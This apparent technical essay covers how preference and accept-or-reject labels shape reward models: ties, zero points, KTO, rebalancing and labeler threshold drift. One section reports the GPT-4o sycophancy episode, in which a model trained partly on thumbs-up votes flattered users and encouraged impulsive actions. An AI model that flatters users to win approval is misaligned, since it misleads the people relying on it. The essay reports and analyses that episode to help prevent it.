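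The theory also doesn't cover a quality threshold, because the threshold depends on utility as well as rank. In the example with B, D and the rejection line, both responses pass in 24% of cases where the labeler prefers B and 48% of cases where the labeler prefers D. The cut therefore depends on the ranking, which positional censoring rules out. The odds of 2 still put B ahead of D, but that follows from the Plackett–Luce model of the line, not from PIRATE's guarantee. PIRATE also returns only an order. It doesn't give the gaps between utilities that reinforcement learning uses, or indicate which responses are acceptable.

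### "Neither" answers and ties in real datasets

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) discarded judgments that neither response was valid. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, and each could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. The last option was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. Annotators could also skip a task they felt unable to rate. Together, skips and "neither" answers left fewer than three usable judgments for under 10% of the pairs.

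Less information is lost than in a dataset with only comparisons, because the same annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. Those ratings retain some information about absolute quality, but a developer who trains only on the published preferences gets none of it.

The later filtering probably matters more for the size of the gaps. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, rounded the result, and excluded the 22% of pairs that scored zero, along with another 10% on which annotators disagreed widely. Suppose three annotators each prefer B to D with probability 0.8 and always call the difference slight. A two-to-one split averages to a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so only unanimous verdicts remain. The odds that a unanimous verdict favors B are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to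 0.88 on a standard scale after the filtering, but removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement.

Public votes on chatbots raise a different problem, since "both are bad" needs a place in a scoring system built for wins and losses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Chatbot Arena data with 128,287 comparisons, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both bad" as 0. A zero makes sense as a measure of how often a model satisfies the user. It is misleading if an analyst reads it as a defeat by the other model. For B and D, with "neither" chosen 2/7 of the time, the results would be:

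| Treatment of "neither" | Apparent odds of B over D |
|---|---|
| Discard it | 4 |
| Count it as a tie, with half a win each | 2.5 |
| Count it as a loss for B | 1.3 |
| Count it as a loss for D | 6 |

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined draws in three sets of Arena votes, the largest with 106,000 comparisons. They coded each vote as a win, a loss or a draw, with no separate code for "both bad", and 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues skipped the updates for draws, the ratings predicted later outcomes, including draws, 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Skipping the updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes did not improve the predictions.

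Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. How close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference. A draw often seems to mean that the question was easy enough for both models to answer well, which is nearly the opposite of "both bad". Combining draws with "both bad" votes therefore hides whether the responses were acceptable.

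The finding applies to ratings of whole models, so it doesn't imply that reward models should ignore ties. Two models of very different ability can give equally good answers to an easy question. The tie is then weak evidence about how the models compare, but it is still evidence that those two answers have similar utilities.

HelpSteer2-Preference offered no tie option, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the error this causes if labelers who see no difference choose at random. They use an extension of Bradley–Terry in which B wins with probability $w_B/(w_B+\theta w_D)$, where $\theta\ge1$ sets how readily labelers declare a tie. If $\theta=2$ and $w_B$ is four times $w_D$, B wins 6 times in 9, D wins once, and the other two are ties. Splitting the ties evenly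 gives 7 to 2, which lowers B's odds from 4 to 3.5. Discarding them raises the odds to 6, which is a larger error.

For any pair, forcing a choice reduces the estimated difference in utility by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.22 when $\theta=2$. Liu and colleagues show how to correct for the reduction, but the correction requires a value for $\theta$, which can't be measured directly from a dataset without ties. They also found that training with ties worked better than training without them, but language models supplied the tie labels in that experiment.

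The assumption of random choice is probably too pessimistic. When two responses in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some labelers who would have declared a tie can evidently find a real difference when they have to choose. Offering a tie option and then asking which response the labeler leans toward would record both the tie and the preference.

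### Feedback that users volunteer

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons leave far larger gaps, because most users never press either. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with a response, and that 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up while 6% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 users, 18 press thumbs-up and 6 press thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 75%. Now suppose a more flattering response satisfies the same 90% but doubles the share of them who press thumbs-up. Approval rises to 86% even though no more users are satisfied, so a developer who trains on these votes also rewards responses for making satisfied users more likely to vote.

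OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

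The checks before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the rollout.

The episode doesn't show how much of the damage came from missing votes. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. Many users may also have really preferred the agreeable answers, in which case those answers would have won even if every user had voted. Asking a random sample of users for a verdict would help separate these explanations, because users would no longer choose whether to vote, while any preference for flattery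 would remain.

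## How an accept or reject answer fixes a zero point

Comparisons between responses to a prompt stay the same if every response's utility rises or falls by the same amount, so they don't set a zero point. An option to reject all the responses provides one, because the developer can define the utility of rejection as zero and measure every response relative to it. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build a reward model on this idea. They take it from economic models of choice, in which a shopper comparing several products can also buy nothing.

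Rejection, called the outside option, again has its own clock in the race. If its utility is $u_0$, the probability that the labeler picks response $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_0}+\sum_j e^{u_j}}=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}},\qquad R_i=u_i-u_0.$$

The probability of rejecting everything has the same denominator and a numerator of 1. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

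$$R_i=\log P(i)-\log P(\text{reject all}).$$

The reward $R_i$ is therefore the log-odds that a labeler accepts the response rather than rejecting it. A developer can observe how often labelers accept and reject the response, so with enough data they can identify the reward, including its additive constant.

In the running example, the weights of A, B, C, D and the rejection option add up to 8.5. Labelers choose A four times as often as they reject everything, so A's reward is log 4, or 1.39. When a labeler judges one response alone, the only alternative is rejection, which has weight 1. A response with weight $w$ and reward $R = \log w$ is therefore accepted with probability $w/(1+w)=\sigma(R)$.

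| Response | Choice weight | Reward | Chance that labelers pick it from all four | Chance that labelers accept it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.39 | 47% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 0.69 | 24% | 67% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 12% | 50% |
| D | 0.5 | −0.69 | 6% | 33% |

In the remaining 12% of answers, labelers reject all four. No ranking could distinguish the two worlds, but labelers reject everything 1.3% of the time in world 1 and 57% of the time in world 2. With ten answers, the developer could usually tell which world they are in.

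This result also depends on the independence property. Suppose the set consists of four paraphrases of C. A labeler who would reject one would reject them all, so half the answers are rejections and each paraphrase is chosen an eighth of the time. The fitted reward is then log(1/4), or −1.39, when the true value is 0. With $m$ near copies, the error is −log $m$. Rho and Lee call independence a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt and say that correlated responses would need a richer model. Samples from one language model are often near copies, so the approximation looks doubtful for large sets. The error is on the cautious side, since it makes the reward too low, and judging responses one at a time avoids it.

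### What a reward of zero means

A reward of zero means that labelers accept the response half the time. Half of them may always accept it while the rest never do, or each labeler may sometimes accept it and sometimes reject it. Only repeated judgments by the same people would distinguish the two cases.

Rho and Lee count a response as acceptable if its reward is above zero. By that rule B passes, even though a third of judgments go against it. For advice about drug interactions, most developers would want a much higher acceptance rate, and the reward required is the log-odds of that rate:

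| Acceptance rate | Reward required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

None of the four responses comes close to 4.6. Even in world 1, where A has a weight of 40, labelers would reject it once in 41 judgments.

The higher figures also depend on the shape of the noise, which mattered little for pairs. If the noise in the accept-or-reject decision were normal with the same standard deviation, a reward of 4.6 would mean a rejection rate of 0.6% instead of 1%. At 6.9, the rate would be 0.007% instead of 0.1%. A developer who wants to rely on a very high acceptance rate should therefore check it directly. It takes about 300 acceptances in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 99%.

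### What the zero point leaves open

The data identify only the difference between a response's utility and the threshold, so a mediocre answer that meets a lenient standard can have the same reward as an excellent one that meets a strict standard. Rho and Lee expect the threshold to vary with the prompt, with a higher one for factual questions than for creative writing, but they never estimate it separately. If acceptance rises over a year, we can't tell from the labels alone whether the responses improved or the labelers became more lenient.

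For the same reason, rewards on different prompts can be compared only as chances of acceptance. A birthday message and an answer about ibuprofen that both score 0.69 each have a two-in-three chance of being accepted, but they may not be equally good, and a bad answer about ibuprofen is more harmful than a bad birthday message.

Accept or reject answers may also be more or less noisy than comparisons. Suppose they are twice as noisy. Acceptance rates for A, B, C and D move toward the middle, to 67%, 59%, 50% and 41%. The zero point stays where it was, but a developer who uses comparisons to measure distance above it will overestimate how often responses are accepted. A response that comparisons place 4.6 above the zero point would be accepted only 91% of the time. To estimate the ratio between the two noise levels, the developer needs both kinds of judgment on at least two responses to the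 same prompt.

The zero point depends on what labelers think rejection leads to. *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis* (Hung, Kurz and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing "none" in a product survey assumes some knowledge of the alternatives outside the survey. A labeler who rejects an answer about ibuprofen might imagine that the user gets a refusal, a referral to a pharmacist, or a better answer on the next attempt. Each outcome would justify a different standard, so the instructions should state which outcome to assume.

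### Why acceptance labels need comparisons

Accept-or-reject labels give little information about the order of responses that nearly everyone accepts. For example, if two responses have weights 400 and 200, labelers accept the better one 99.75% of the time and the other 99.5% of the time, but in a direct comparison they prefer the better one two times in three. The information in a single yes-or-no answer is $p(1-p)$, so it would take about 13,400 acceptance labels on each response to estimate the difference between them as precisely as 100 comparisons do. For A and B, whose acceptance rates are closer to 50%, about 240 labels on each would be enough.

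Comparisons fix the differences between A, B, C and D but not their overall level, so they work well with acceptance labels. Once the differences are known, an acceptance label on any one response helps to place all four. Labels on C, the borderline response, are the most informative. If the differences were known exactly, 100 labels on C would fix the level of the whole set with a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for 100 labels on A and 1.0 for 100 labels on a response that passes 99% of the time.

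### One button or two questions

The simplest design adds a "none of these" button to an ordinary choice, but a labeler who presses it gives no information about how the responses compare. Consumer researchers had the same problem with conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose among hypothetical products that differ in features and price. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, studied a remedy called dual response. Respondents must first choose the best of the available products, then answer again with a no-choice option included.

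In the race between clocks, the labeler's favorite response has the same chance of beating rejection whichever response it is, 7.5/8.5 in the running example. The single button therefore loses the order of the responses in 12% of answers. Dual response always records it, so it gives 13% more information about the differences between responses. In world 2, where labelers reject everything 57% of the time, it gives 2.3 times as much as the single button. Both designs give the same information about the zero point, provided the labeler's impressions don't change between the two questions.

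This agrees with Brazell and colleagues, who recommend dual response when many people may choose "none" and when tastes differ. In the earlier example of strict and lenient labelers, asking for a forced choice first would have recorded the true 130 to 70 split between B and D.

Two further results from Brazell and colleagues affect how far the zero point can be trusted. In two conjoint studies, adding or removing the no-choice option caused little systematic violation of the independence property. People also chose "none" more because the options were unattractive than because the decision was hard. If difficulty had been the main reason, a pair of excellent but closely matched responses would look unacceptable.

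Other researchers are more wary. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option affects how people decide even when they don't select it. Sawtooth Software, which makes survey software, advises its users to treat the share of "none" answers as relative, not absolute, and warns that the weight of "none" varies significantly with the number of product features on the screen. All of this evidence concerns products, so it may not carry over unchanged to judgments of AI responses.

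Respondents may also use different criteria to answer the two questions. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that respondents applied a budget constraint when deciding whether they would buy their preferred product, but not when picking it. Their dual-response model was 30% more efficient, measured by Fisher information, than a standard single-response model, but that figure reflects both the change in format and the change in model.

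A labeler could similarly pick the most helpful response and only then consider whether it is safe. Suppose the favorite is a fluent answer that includes a dangerous dose, and the labeler rejects it. An analyst who assumes a single utility would conclude that every other response is unacceptable too, since they all ranked lower. But a plainer answer might have passed. Asking for a verdict on each response, instead of only on the favorite, avoids this mistake.

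### One label per response

Some training methods use only such verdicts. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for data in which each response has one label, desirable or undesirable. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, by increasing the value

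$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

where $r=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to write the response, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which measures how far training has moved the model on average. It resembles an acceptability threshold, but it doesn't come from labelers. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it once for each small batch of examples, across different prompts. Removing $z_0$ lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

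We also can't use the sign of $r$ to decide whether a response is acceptable. A language model's probabilities for all possible responses must add up to one, so it can't make every response more likely than before, even if every one is acceptable. Setting a zero point requires a separate model whose scores can be all positive or all negative.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO as a training method on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, one model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO, and it still scored 50.0% when they trained it with KTO on only one response from each pair. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after they discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

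However, these experiments started from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. When labelers prefer A to B, B is labeled undesirable, although two thirds of them would accept it. If labelers compared all six pairs equally often, B would be labeled "desirable" 60% of the time in both world 1 and world 2. The results show that one label per response is enough to train a good model, but they don't show that the labels contain a zero point. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed reference point, preferences alone don't determine the values that people experience.

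Later work gives a more mixed picture of how single labels compare with pairs. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, tested KTO against two methods, DDRO and their own RDRO, that train a model to imitate the distribution of accepted responses. They also trained DPO and SimPO on the original pairs from which the single labels came. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

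| Method | Feedback | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | One label per response | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| DDRO | One label per response | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | One label per response | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| DPO | Pairs | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| SimPO | Pairs | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

Pairs did better than single labels on both Qwen models, but single labels did better on the smaller Llama model. On the larger Llama model, KTO did worse than DPO, while the other two single-label methods did better than DPO. The better format evidently depends on the model and the loss as well as on the information in the labels.

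DDRO and RDRO also assume that labelers accept the same share of the reference model's responses on every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, and find that using the wrong share does little harm to win rates. But for a safety floor, we need to know the share itself. If the reference model writes A, B, C and D equally often, labelers accept 92% of its responses in world 1 and 15% in world 2. In world 2, a model that perfectly imitated the accepted responses would write A 48% of the time, although labelers reject A in 71% of judgments.

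### Graded scales with learned thresholds

A yes-or-no label has one threshold, but a graded scale has several, whose positions a developer can learn from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Earlier methods gave strong preferences extra weight or margin in amounts chosen by hand. The paper instead uses ordinal regression, in which ordered thresholds $\zeta_k$ divide a continuous scale into grades. The probability of a grade no higher than $k$ is $\sigma(\zeta_k-s)$, where $s$ is the difference in reward between the two responses.

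The experiments covered three models and two datasets with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its largest lead was on Llama with HelpSteer2, where it scored 84.3% against 80.2% for the best hand-set method. It also predicted the strength of preferences better, coming within one grade of the human judgment on 72.5% of 448 held-out examples, compared with at most 48.7% for thresholds fitted afterward to ordinary reward models.

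Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of a mistake, measured by the gap in reward, fell by 87% compared with plain Bradley–Terry. That figure is hard to interpret because their training penalizes large thresholds, which shrinks the whole scale of rewards and may account for part of the fall. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on the scale of rewards, fell from 433 to 282.

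These thresholds divide differences between two responses, so they don't fix a zero point. "Significantly better" fits A compared with D equally well in both worlds. The same mathematics would fix a zero point if labelers graded each response alone, for example as unacceptable, acceptable or excellent. The developer could set the threshold for "acceptable" at zero and learn the threshold for "excellent". If the learned threshold were 2, labelers would call A excellent 35% of the time, B 21% and D 6%. Such a scale would also help distinguish responses that nearly everyone accepts, because the higher threshold still divides them.

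### Rebalancing moves the zero point

Developers often even out a dataset in which one label is much more common than the other. With comparisons this does no harm, since the order in which two responses appear is arbitrary. With acceptance labels it moves the zero point. Rho and Lee, drawing on a 1977 result by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, give the reward that a model learns from a resampled dataset as

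$$R'_i=R_i+\log\frac{H_i}{Q_i}-\log\frac{H_0}{Q_0}.$$

$Q_i$ is the original share of answers that choose response $i$, and $Q_0$ is the original share that reject every response. $H_i$ and $H_0$ are the same shares after resampling.

Suppose labelers judge responses one at a time and accept 10% of them, and the developer resamples the data to get equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Resampling raises every score by log(0.5/0.1) − log(0.5/0.9) = log 9, or about 2.2. A response that labelers reject nine times in ten then scores zero, and anything slightly better counts as acceptable. If labelers had accepted 90%, the same procedure would have lowered every score by about 2.2 and made the model too strict.

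Developers can rebalance accept and reject answers if they record the original shares. Under Rho and Lee's formula, rebalancing adds the same known constant to every reward, so the differences between rewards don't change and a developer can subtract the constant afterward. This is useful when rejections are rare and the developer wants to collect extra ones. Rho and Lee conclude that developers should never rebalance, which is a stricter rule than their formula supports.

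The correction must match how the data was resampled. If the developer balances acceptances and rejections separately within each prompt, each prompt's scores shift by their own amount, which removes most of what the labels contributed. With A, B, C and D equally common, A's score would be 1.28 in world 1 and 0.84 in world 2, positive in both. Datasets made by splitting pairs into one desirable and one undesirable response are already balanced this way.

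Weighting the loss has the same effect as resampling. For KTO with ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each desirable example 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one. In a reward model fitted by logistic regression, these weights would give a score of zero to a response that only 6% to 9% of labelers accept. KTO has no zero point based on acceptance for the weights to shift, but a developer who used the same weights for a safety filter would set its threshold far too low. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight instead.

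### Approval votes compared with rankings

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a direct comparison of thresholds and rankings. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues consider residents voting on how a city should spend a fixed budget. Each voter's values for the projects add up to 1. The city wants the highest total value but sees only the votes. Benadè and colleagues measure a voting format by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total to the total that the best voting rule achieves.

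| Voting format | Distortion with $m$ projects |
|---|---|
| Each voter's best affordable set | Proportional to $m$, no better than ignoring the votes |
| Full ranking by value | About $\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Approval of everything above one fixed threshold | At least proportional to $\sqrt m$ |
| Approval with a threshold drawn at random | At most proportional to $(\log m)^2$ |

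A single fixed threshold does no better than a ranking because it can fail to separate a much better project from the rest. Take 100 projects, of which the city can afford one, and let voters approve any project worth at least 0.1. They might all approve the same six projects, one worth 0.5 to each voter and the other five worth 0.1. The votes for all six are identical, so a city that picks among them at random gets a third of the possible value on average. If the threshold is slightly higher, nobody approves anything when every voter values one project at 0.1 and the others at about 0.009.

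Suppose the city draws the threshold at random from 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.64. In the case with six approved projects, two of the seven thresholds single out the best project, and in the other case four do. No single threshold works for every set of values, but every set has some threshold that is informative. A fixed threshold has the same weakness as acceptance labels on responses that nearly everyone accepts, and varying the standard helps for the same reason that a graded scale does.

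Benadè and colleagues found that threshold votes had a small practical benefit when they simulated voters' values to match real votes from Boston's 2015 and 2016 budget elections. With ten projects and a non-random rule that minimizes distortion, threshold votes did best, but every format lost only 2–3% of the possible value. They tuned the threshold on separate data, which they acknowledge probably gave threshold votes an advantage.

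These threshold votes are also relative to the other options in the set. To make the values add up to 1, Benadè and colleagues suggest asking voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and to approve those that would get at least 100. A labeler who divided the points among A, B, C and D in proportion to their choice weights would give them 533, 267, 133 and 67, and would approve the first three in both worlds. Approval can fix a zero point only if the question refers to a standard outside the set, such as whether the answer is fit to show a patient.

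## How far the line of acceptability moves

An accept-or-reject label doesn't mention any other response, so it looks absolute. But each labeler applies a personal standard, and some are stricter than others. Suppose that labeler $l$ accepts response $i$ when its perceived utility exceeds a threshold $t_l$. As before, the log-odds of acceptance are the difference $u_i - t_l$, so the label measures quality minus strictness. Take a lenient labeler whose threshold has a choice weight of 1, as in the running example, and a strict one whose threshold has a weight of 6:

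| Response | Lenient labeler accepts | Strict labeler accepts | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| C | 50% | 14% | 32% |
| D | 33% | 8% | 21% |

The two labelers see the same utilities and would rank the responses the same way, but out of 100 responses as good as A, the lenient labeler accepts 80 and the strict one accepts 40. The pooled acceptance rate also depends on how the labels are divided between them. If the lenient labeler supplied three quarters of the labels, A's rate would rise from 60% to 70%. If the strict labeler judged only A and the lenient one judged only B, B would look better, with a rate of 67% against A's 40%.

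A developer can separate the quality of responses from the strictness of labelers if the labelers judge some of the same responses. For A, the labelers' log-odds of acceptance are 1.39 and −0.41, which differ by 1.79, the logarithm of 6. The difference is the same for B, C and D, so the developer can fit one threshold per labeler along with the utilities. With 100 shared responses of A's quality, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.32.

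This still doesn't settle which labeler is right, because the labels determine only the differences between utilities and thresholds, so the developer has to choose a reference. One option is anchor items, which are responses whose verdicts the developer sets in advance. For instance, declaring that C lies exactly on the line makes the lenient labeler's threshold the correct one. Written rules serve the same purpose before labeling starts, by bringing the labelers' thresholds closer together.

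### Standards shift as bad cases become rare

A person's threshold can move, which makes it harder to correct for than a fixed difference in strictness. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this in seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the one closest to response labeling, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps to about 4%. As unethical proposals became rare, these students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itching plant and call it a remedy for itching. The students who saw a stable mix kept their standard.

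The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening and when 21 judged whether dots were blue or purple. In both experiments, the share of the target category fell from 50% to 6%. Judgments changed more over time when the category became rarer, and Levari and colleagues use a regression coefficient to measure how much this extra change depended on an item's position on the scale. The coefficient was 5.1 for the proposals (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), 4.8 for the faces (3.1 to 6.5) and 12.5 for the dots (8.9 to 16.1). These coefficients are not percentages, and the scales differ between experiments.

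Coefficients within one experiment are easier to compare. In a version with 91 students, the coefficient was 22.0 with ordinary instructions, 27.8 when researchers asked students to stay consistent, and 15.3 when they also offered a $10 bonus to the most consistent students. The bonus reduced the drift but didn't stop it, and the request alone didn't help. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the drift either.

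Other research had found the opposite effect: people who search luggage X-rays for weapons miss more of them when weapons are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. They analyzed data from 51 people who judged whether dots were blue, both with and without being told after each answer if it was right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. In a pilot, the shifts were 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 with it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their errors are false alarms and become reluctant to say "blue".

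The broadening without feedback seems less reliable than the narrowing with feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, clearly replicated the narrowing but found only a weak, statistically insignificant broadening. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found the broadening for judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also describe later work by Levari in which the broadening shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme cases. One explanation is that people judge each case against the range they have recently seen. If so, keeping a few severe cases in the labelers' queue could help stop the line from moving for milder ones.

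### Quality checks can move the line too

Labeling companies often give labelers feedback on items with known answers, which they mix in to check the work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested how these checks affected 290 users of DiagnosUs, a medical labeling app, who judged whether images of white blood cells showed a cancerous cell. A third of the images were checks with feedback. The researchers varied the share of checks that showed a cancerous cell, but kept it at 20% among the other images.

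When 20% of the checks were cancerous, individual users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% of the checks were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but flagged more normal ones, so the two kinds of error were more evenly balanced. Users couldn't see how the share of cancerous checks had been set, but it moved the line they drew between normal and cancerous cells, even though the images they were asked to label had the same mix in both groups.

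Majority votes don't remove a shift that labelers share. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed one, and a majority of seven people missed more. In the field experiment, pooling nine yes-or-no labels still missed 28% of the cancerous cells when the checks were unbalanced. An image classifier trained on those labels missed 24%.

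The best remedy under those unbalanced checks was to ask for probabilities and correct them with the check items:

$$\log\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)}=\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta.$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $f(p)$ is the corrected one, $\beta$ moves the line, and $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the scale. Correcting each person's answers separately wasn't enough, because the averages of the corrected answers were still too low. A second correction, applied to those averages, reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. This method requires check items with known correct answers. Pathologists can supply those answers for blood cells, but for the acceptability of a response they have to come from the developer's own policy.

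### Early scores and later scores

The order in which people see items affects the scores they give, even when the overall mix of items stays the same. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed 50 online workers ten circles, one at a time, and asked them where each circle ranked by size within the full set. The workers were in two groups, and both groups saw the same five large circles last. Workers who had started with small circles gave the large ones an average score of 8.99 out of 10, while workers who had already seen large circles gave them 6.78.

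In another experiment, 240 workers judged five circles in every possible order, and the scores at the start of the sequence were bunched together. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what is coming. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, the most accurate score for an item that ranks $r$th from the bottom among the first $t$ items is $r/(t+1)$, so the first item gets 1/2 whatever its quality.

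These workers had to judge relative size, so the experiments probably overstate the drift for a question like "Is this answer fit to show a patient?" But a new labeler with only a vague idea of the standard is in a similar position, so it would be sensible to have labelers judge a varied practice set before their labels count.

### Drift while a model improves

Training changes what labelers see. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) reports that the share of harmful responses on its test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds of training, a larger drop than in any of Levari's experiments.

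Suppose that a language model writes A, B, C and D equally often in the first round, and that training then doubles the choice weight of every response. With the threshold's weight fixed at 1, acceptance should rise from 57.5% to 71%. The result changes if the labelers' line moves between rounds:

| Threshold weight in round 2 | Overall acceptance in round 2 | Acceptance of a response as good as the original D |
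|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 71% | 33% |
| 2 (stricter) | 57.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 (more lenient) | 82% | 50% |

If labelers become stricter at the same rate as the model improves, the improvement doesn't show up in the acceptance rate. A reward model trained on both rounds also gets conflicting labels for equally good responses, and may learn to be overcautious. Greater leniency is more dangerous, because labelers wrongly accept more responses while the acceptance rate suggests rapid progress. The experiments with feedback suggest a shift toward leniency, since a labeler who learns from check items that nearly every response is fine becomes more reluctant to reject one.

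Researchers can't tell the three rows apart from acceptance rates on new responses, but they can if every round includes the same anchor items. If the original C were an anchor, labelers would accept it 50%, 33% or 67% of the time in the second round, depending on the row. With 100 judgments of C per round, the standard error of the estimated shift would be about 0.29, small enough to detect a change of 0.69. Anchors should lie near the line, because acceptance rates for clear cases hardly change when the line moves. None of the drift experiments used responses from language models, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

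### Disagreement about safety

In *Safe RLHF*, labelers judged safety and helpfulness separately. They agreed with one another 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In quality inspections, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. Separate questions probably help because labelers don't have to weigh helpfulness against risk.

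Still, 66.53% agreement is low, given that two people flipping coins would agree half the time. The labelers judged responses as safe or unsafe and also ranked them by harmlessness, but Dai and colleagues give only one agreement figure for safety, so we can't tell whether the labelers agreed more on the judgments than on the rankings.

The verdict can also depend on which labelers a developer keeps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Because inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient, their errors don't cancel out.

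The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation in which panels of five raters called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they get 18.6% from these counts, but the two add up to 28, which would be 18.7% of 150 prompts. If that is the source of the figure, removing the inconsistent raters changes the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

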